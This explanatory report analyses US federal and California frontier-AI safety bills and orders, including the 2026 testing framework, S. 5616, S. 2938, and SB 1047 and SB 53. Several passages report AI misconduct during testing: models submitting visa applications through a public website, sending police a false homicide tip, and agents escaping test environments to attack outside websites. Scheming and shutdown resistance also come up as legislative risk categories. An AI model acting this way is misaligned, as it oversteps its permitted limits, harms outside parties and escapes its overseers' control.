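If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1, the government's window could open 30 days earlier, on September 1. In an earlier draft, the requested period was 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

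Trump's 2026 order uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, whereas Biden's used a public compute threshold. A model that was very good at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not be covered by Trump's order. Biden's order required companies to provide information, while Trump's invites them to share a model. Trump's order also rules out using its framework to create any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for a new model.

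The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the lead roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the Commerce Department consulting through the director of NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, but the order does not require this.

Officials said they had met the August 1 deadline. They would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

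Further arrangements followed in the fall, including the self-policing accord of September 29. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise," Rugaber and colleagues reported, but by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

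The White House hardened its language in October. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing, 19 of them in August and one in May. Another of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had recently set up, responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It also cited no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the companies, which is a weak basis for a legal duty. A company that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration and perhaps losing government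 contracts, but it is hard to identify a law it would break merely by failing to report.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

One argument for voluntary testing is that useful evaluations often depend on the developer's cooperation. Testers often need a version of the model without its safeguards, help from the engineers who built it, and quick answers about odd results. A cooperative company will provide these, while one acting under compulsion may provide only what the law specifies. Voluntary agreements also took effect quickly, when Congress could not pass even an uncontroversial authorization. And the government can test any model already on sale without the developer's agreement, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

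Developers may also feel pressure to participate even though participation is voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the June order as "voluntary in form" but stresses how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Competitors that have seen this may well decide to participate.

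That kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a rule because it depends on who is president and which companies he is annoyed with, and a company can't know in advance what it must do to comply.

When testing is voluntary, the developers that refuse it are likely to be the ones that most need it. If six companies were racing to release similar models, one that was a month behind and short of money, with a small safety team, would have the most to gain from skipping the 30 days of testing that the other five accepted. The Next Web notes that the June order would let it decline without penalty. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks.

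An office that needs companies' consent to test their models also has a reason not to publish results that would embarrass them. There is no evidence that this is why CAISI stopped publishing, but the public now has no federal test results to compare with developers' own reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors that they choose. That overstates the case, because government testers do examine some models before release, although people outside government cannot use results that are not published.

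No frontier developer has publicly refused to take part in the June framework, but this is weak evidence that the framework works, because the government hasn't disclosed who takes part and a refusal could easily go unnoticed. Voluntary testing seems adequate for learning about the models of willing companies. Officials can't rely on it to learn that an unwilling company has a dangerous model. For that, developers would need at least a legal duty to notify them, which the 2024 authorizing bills would not have created.

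### Pending bills on CAISI

H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, would require NIST's director to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by law, "subject to the availability of appropriations," according to the text on Bill Sponsor. It would put the center in section 5304 of the same statute that H.R. 9497 would have amended in 2024 to create its own center. It describes the center's purpose in nearly the same terms as H.R. 9497, but adds "reliability" and "security." A substitute text for H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, includes a section on "advancement and reliability," a phrase from H.R. 9497's title.

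The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that comes closer to incident reporting. NIST would run a national database of AI flaws and failures, with common definitions so that reports from different industries could be compared. Contributing would be voluntary for companies, whereas the draft Great American AI Act would both give CAISI a legal mandate and require large developers to report.

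OpenAI, which signed the 2024 letter, was again asking policymakers in 2026 to give the center more money and support.

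## Bills that would let the federal government stop a release

None of the bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law would have let the institute act on a bad test result. Three later Senate proposals would tie a model's release more closely to safety information. A December 2024 bill and a draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would let the government forbid a release. A September 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in government testing, but the model would not have to pass.

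To compare the bills, suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual threshold, and plans to sell access to it in the United States. In the company's tests, the finished model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. Its safeguards stop most such requests, but not all.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024, with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and forbids the regulator to require evaluations for any others. A model that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown would matter under the bill only if this added to one of those five risks. California's SB 53, by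 contrast, counts loss of control as a risk in its own right.

The regulator would be a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its head, an under secretary with national security experience, would need Senate confirmation. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, and eight federal agencies would each lend it at least one employee. The bill would authorize $50 million, five times the amount in H.R. 9497 for its testing center.

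The imaginary company would come under the bill as soon as it took steps to start training. It would not need to get permission for the training run or announce it. But it would have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming and for reducing the five risks during development. Those standards could include rules on training data, such as a requirement to leave out detailed papers on virology. The company would also have to protect the model's weights according to federal cybersecurity standards and report to the office on how it was carrying out both sets of standards. The commerce secretary would set the deadlines, so the first report could be due before training or well into it.

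S. 5616 would also cover suppliers. Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order, would have to report the centers' locations. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers.

Before release, the company would run an evaluation designed by the office to compare what people can do with the model to a baseline of what they could do without any frontier model. If a novice with a search engine could complete three of ten steps toward growing the virus, and a novice with the model could complete seven, the office would focus on the four additional steps.

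The company would then send the results to the under secretary with written notice that it wanted to release the model. The under secretary could open a review, and would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. If the review found that the model still posed "insufficiently mitigated" biological risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit the release but would have to explain why. The company could improve its safeguards and request another review, or appeal to the commerce secretary, and each of these could take another 90 days. A company that gave notice in early January and lost at every stage might not have a final answer until October. S. 5616 does not provide for an appeal to a court, though the company could presumably sue under general administrative law.

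Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

S. 5616 bans the release of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, but it doesn't expressly require a developer to wait while a review is under way. Its definition of a covered model also includes only models "accessible to users in the United States," which, read literally, excludes unreleased models. Regulations could probably have fixed the first problem, but the second would have needed an amendment or a court willing to read the definition broadly.

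The Senate sent S. 5616 to the Commerce Committee the day Romney introduced it. The Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney retired at the same time, so the bill had no realistic chance of passing. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill defines "deploy" in almost the same words as S. 5616.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

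The program would test for a much wider range of dangers than S. 5616 allows. These include weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (an AI system deceiving the people who run it), and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. They also include loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," such as a chatbot that writes 600 words when a user asks for 500. This breadth would be a serious defect in a licensing law, but it matters less here because the definitions guide what testers look for and don't decide whether a model can go on sale.

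The imaginary company's duties would again begin when it took steps to start training. The department could ask for the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Government red teams would then try to get past the safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers. If they found the virus problem, the department would describe it in a formal report to the company. The company could still release the model, because the bill requires it only to take part in the program and hand over what the department requests.

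Under S. 2938, a company that refused to hand over a model's weights could not lawfully release the model and would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day. S. 5616 had set $1 million a day as the maximum fine.

Press coverage often described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on sale until it met required safety criteria, and the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval." The bill sets no such criteria and grants no power to reject a model. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) is closer to the text. It notes that the Energy Department would get no regulatory oversight of developers, but calls the bill's mix of mandatory disclosure and penalties a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

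That worry seems fair, because the bill sets no deadline for testing and requires only that requested material be "necessary to carry out the program." The department could delay a release for months by repeatedly asking for more material, without ever rejecting the model.

Hawley and Blumenthal also meant the program to prepare for later regulation. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year. The program would also have to draw up options for controlling artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

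LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill after the day it was introduced, when the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, so a Senate vote alone would not have made the bill law that fall.

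### The Senate draft of September 2026

Meanwhile, the senators best placed to advance a bill were working on one of their own: John Thune, now the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, Thune's partner on the 2023 bill about high-impact systems. On September 10, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce it as early as the following week.

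The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the terms come mainly from anonymous aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report of September 11, described three main parts:

- a "duty of care," under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks;
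- a government power to block the release of models it considers unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court;
- a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

Three days later, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable."

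Under these terms, the imaginary company would probably keep records during training to show how it had considered the virus risk and what it had done about it. The commerce secretary could ask for the records and send auditors to test the model. If the auditors confirmed the problem, the government could block the release, and the company could go to court. Nobody outside the talks knew whether the company would have to give notice before release or wait for the auditors to finish. It was also unclear whether the company would have to prove the model safe or the government would have to prove it dangerous. The burden of proof could decide the case, because evidence about a new model's dangers is often inconclusive.

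The senators disagreed about how far to go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks as well as with biological and nuclear weapons. Cruz said the bill was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

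President Trump said on September 14 that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a new law. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident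 posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz objected, which defeated the request. He said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

### The argument over approval before release

The case for requiring approval starts from the fact that reporting may not prevent harm. If someone has already used the imaginary model to grow a virus, an incident report may help investigators, but it comes too late for the people infected. The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and no later order can recall the copies. Even with a report before release, of the kind Biden's order required, officials could only try to persuade the developer not to release the model.

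Supporters also doubt that companies will hold back their own products. Senator Brian Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of shareholder profit. A company that delays a dangerous model bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the harm from releasing it would fall on others.

Testing before release will miss some problems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers such testing important "but not enough" in substance and wants lawmakers to also require developers to report harmful events after release. Warner's bill includes both, while S. 5616 and S. 2938 have no standing system for incident reports. A veto over release also does little about harm during development. Anthropic's model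 submitted its visa applications during testing, when no release decision was at issue.

Requiring federal approval before release makes the most sense for sudden, irreversible harms, such as an engineered epidemic. The case is much weaker for the labor-market effects in S. 2938, which would probably develop slowly enough for Congress to respond to reports.

Opponents' most practical objection is delay. Ninety days is a long time in this industry, and S. 5616 doesn't make clear whether an updated model would need a new evaluation. Waiting can also reduce safety, since a model that is good at finding software flaws helps the people who repair them. Supporters can reply that the period could be shorter, such as Warner's 45 days, and that S. 5616 lets the under secretary skip the review of a model that looks harmless. A firm deadline would at least limit the wait, but S. 2938 doesn't set one.

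The government may also lack the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous, given CAISI's small budget and turnover of directors. The Energy Department is better equipped, since it has long experience in national security research and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but S. 2938 would give it no new money. S. 5616 would reduce the government's work by having developers run the evaluations themselves, but officials would then have to trust the results or ask for more material. Officials also tend to be blamed more for approving a dangerous product than for holding back a useful one, so an office that couldn't tell the two apart would probably err toward delay.

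Cruz's objection about power is harder to answer with money. An administration could use a veto to punish a developer it disliked, and a phrase like "insufficiently mitigated" is vague enough to allow that. The obvious protection is court review, which the 2026 draft includes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would instead rely on emergency orders.

Critics of licensing also argue that it favors large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more revenue. The compute threshold addresses much of this concern, since few companies exceed it. But S. 5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer and has no revenue test, so a startup that adapted a large open model could face the same review as OpenAI. A revenue test like California's would largely solve this problem.

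The objection about foreign rivals is the most difficult. Cruz described AI development as a race with China, while Thune said Congress could set guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead." S. 5616 would apply to a Chinese model offered to Americans as well as to a domestic one, but only above 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek's models were below that in late 2025. An American company could therefore be waiting for approval while a Chinese competitor released a similar model freely. How much a veto achieves depends on how far behind the competitor is. If a foreign developer would publish the same dangerous ability six months later, blocking the American model would delay its release by six months, which would help only if vaccine makers, software companies and others used the time to prepare.

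## California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed in 2024

Almost four months before Romney introduced his bill, the California legislature passed one that addressed dangerous releases without giving any official the power to block them. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would have assessed the risk before release, and the state attorney general could have sued those that assessed it badly.

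Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024. Wiener won the November 2026 election to succeed Nancy Pelosi in Congress, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, at average cloud prices when training began.

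The cost test would have mattered more as computation became cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price per operation halved, the same run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model because the cost was below its $100 million threshold.

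A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the drafters meant the original developer to stay responsible for the modified copy, but they seem to have made a mistake. The text counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap modifications that remove a model's safeguards.

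The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," a term that covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties," and its damage threshold was half the $1 billion in SB 53.

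### Duties to report

A developer would have had to produce four main documents:

| Document | Who would receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol, redacted | The public and the attorney general | Before training, and within 30 days of a material change |
| Independent auditor's report, redacted | The public and the attorney general | Every year from 2026 |
| Statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | The attorney general | Within 30 days of first release, then every year |
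| Safety incident report | The attorney general | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident |

The protocol was an early version of what later laws call a frontier AI framework. It would have had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It would also have had to contain procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty of care if they worked, so a developer could not have complied by following a weak protocol. The auditor would have checked compliance with the safety duties as well as the paperwork.

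Reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorized use to cause a critical harm. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but it didn't have to hurt anyone. For example, a developer that discovered the theft of weights for a model that could help make a virus would have had 72 hours to report it.

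The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who reported violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. The same protection would have applied to reports of an unreasonable risk from any AI model, including one too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers would have had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

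### Duties to act

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against sophisticated attackers and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to shut off their access.

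Suppose the company with the virus problem had spent $300 million on training computation. A federal official could forbid the release under Romney's bill, whereas SB 1047 would have let the company decide whether its safeguards were good enough. If it released the model and a novice used it to grow the virus, the attorney general could have sued. The court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with competitors', and how thoroughly the company had investigated the risk. The civil penalty could have reached $30 million (10% of the training cost) for a first violation and $90 million (30%) for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order.

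These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that merely filed an incident report late would probably have owed no fine, although a court could have ordered it to comply. SB 1047 was therefore much stricter about developers' conduct than about late reporting. The later state laws kept mostly the reporting duties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 left out safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the tech industry.

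### Amendments and votes

Legislators amended the bill ten times after Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the June amendments, which narrowed the bill to very large models, clarified who was liable for modified ones, and addressed complaints that nobody can shut down an open model once others have copied it.

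The largest changes came in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener:

- dropped plans for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency overseen by a nine-member board;
- replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence cases;
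- removed the threat of perjury charges over false certifications;
- limited fines to violations that caused harm or imminent danger;
- added the permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning;
- required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which previously would have gone only to the new regulator.

Together these amendments weakened enforcement but gave the public more information.

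The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the bill had become milder, perhaps because few people outside the field had noticed it in May. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate had more than enough votes, but the Assembly was six short of the 54 needed, and the legislature let the veto stand.

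### Who took which side

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, in a post that iSideWith reproduces.

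Roll Call (2024) reports that Google and Mozilla opposed the bill, and Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Meta and some well-known researchers did too. Researchers who spoke against the bill included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Leading developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic had asked in July for many of the changes that Wiener then made. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

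Trade associations were more hostile. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, told Newsom that the bill would undermine innovation and weaken national security. In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), another trade group, opponents argued that it "regulates model development instead of misuse." Punishing misuse is simpler when the police can find the culprit and the damage is limited, but it is a poor way to deal with an engineered epidemic, which only the developer may have a chance to prevent.

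The most unusual opponents were eight California Democrats in the US House: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. They wrote to Newsom on August 15 to urge a veto. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) gave their reasons in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly.

They argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped." They preferred to prevent biological and nuclear weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They also feared that developers of open models might keep their weights private to avoid liability, or publish them from another state, in which case Californians could still download them. And they thought Congress should handle a matter with national and international consequences.

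The concern about open models was fair, because taking reasonable care might sometimes have meant keeping a model's weights private. But Calvin stresses that the developer would have been liable only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have been responsible.

The argument for leaving the matter to Congress was weaker. Writing for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied that members of a gridlocked Congress were obstructing progress in the states. H.R. 9497, which Lofgren cosponsored that September, would have imposed no duties on developers.

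Lofgren and Eshoo objected to parts of SB 1047, but they supported its whistleblower protections and called its new public reporting requirements a positive change. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the members of Congress who had opposed the bill to enact the parts they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

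Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024).

His objection had merit, because Biden's order had set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences and SB 1047 had no equivalent. A state agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold from 2027, but not its $100 million cost test, so a cheap biological model would still have been outside the bill.

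Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. That seems right. A law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers, and the obvious remedy was to add a lower threshold for specialized models. Newsom also did not stick to his objection to the threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 operations.

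Newsom also argued that the bill failed to consider whether a system worked in "high-risk environments," made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. By this reasoning, a small model that helps run a power grid needs more oversight than a much larger one used for simple writing tasks.

A general-purpose model can be used for both ordinary and dangerous tasks. The sponsors based the bill on what a model could do because attackers choose how to misuse it. A developer can't know all its customers' plans, but it can test whether its model helps people make weapons. Newsom's approach suits harms that depend on the setting, such as the biased decisions about jobs or loans that the Thune–Klobuchar bill addressed, but is much less suited to bioterrorism. He also exaggerated the burden on basic functions,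 because the bill required developers to guard against critical harms and set no standards for ordinary tasks like writing invitations.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science." He pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Wiener had already answered this objection while promoting the bill, saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen." The bill's tests, audits and incident reports would have produced evidence, and the bill required the state's guidance to be consistent with the institute's. The Trump administration soon renamed and redirected the institute, so it was not a dependable substitute for a state law.

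Newsom argued that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill provided for this better than he suggested in his veto message. The state would have updated the bill's compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance every year, and the "reasonable care" standard would have become more demanding as industry practice improved.

Finally, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, agreed. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same figure against the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Senator Scott Wiener's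 *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* describes the bill as "light touch." An audit would have been a small cost for a company that could spend $100 million on computation for one model. The liability was less predictable and probably worried developers more.

Unlike some other opponents, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He raised no specific objection to incident reports, audits or whistleblower protection, which left room for a bill focused on disclosure.

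Two years after the veto, Newsom reconsidered some of the bill's duties to act. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked outside websites, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a "kill switch" and independent checks (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Wiener said Newsom should have kept the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

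The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which go beyond SB 1047 in places. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it gave no agency the power to order a shutdown, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order one. The recommendations, published in November 2026, need legislation to take effect.

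### The working group and "trust but verify"

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that outside experts would help the state develop guardrails. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. The report took no position on any particular bill.

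Under the group's "trust but verify" approach, companies would disclose how they obtain data, manage safety and security, test models before release, and track the effects afterward. Outsiders could check these disclosures in several ways. For example, a developer might publish a test showing that its model gives no useful help with viruses. An independent laboratory could repeat the test, and a "safe harbor" would protect it from legal action if it acted in good faith. An employee who knew that the company had left out a worse result could report it without fear of dismissal. If the model later helped someone cause harm, the government would learn of it through an adverse event report.

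The group disagreed with parts of Newsom's reasoning. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and suggested improving them, such as by counting a model's users as well as its training compute, and by replacing a measure that stops working. It also accepted evidence from simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, rather than waiting for observed harm. Both positions were closer to Wiener's than to those in the veto message.

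The group was more cautious than SB 1047, though, about what the law should require. Its eight principles did not include a shutdown capability, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or a new standard of liability. They focused on transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblowers and incident reporting. Two of these, public disclosure and whistleblower protection, were parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had supported. Three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

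## California's SB 53, the first state law in force

SB 53 began as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The California Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the reporting duties. Newsom signed the final bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish frontier AI frameworks and follow them. It does not prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models.

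### Two classes of developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have many more obligations than the others.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
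| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Seven basic facts | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

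Under SB 53, a startup with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for the fine, so competitors and injured people cannot collect it under the act.

A framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds a developer uses to decide that a capability is dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased weights. The Assembly committee that reviewed the bill read this as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it rarely uses them.

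The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

Suppose the company with the virus problem has $2 billion in revenue. Before or at release, it would have to publish a summary of its bioweapons assessment, including the result. It could redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but would have to describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It could still release the model unless its own framework prohibited that.

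The summaries for Cal OES cover models a company uses internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Developers publish transparency reports only when they release a model, so those reports can't cover dangers that arise while the model is still inside the company. Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

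### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act lists four kinds of incident:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights," but only if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk," meaning that the catastrophe has actually happened;
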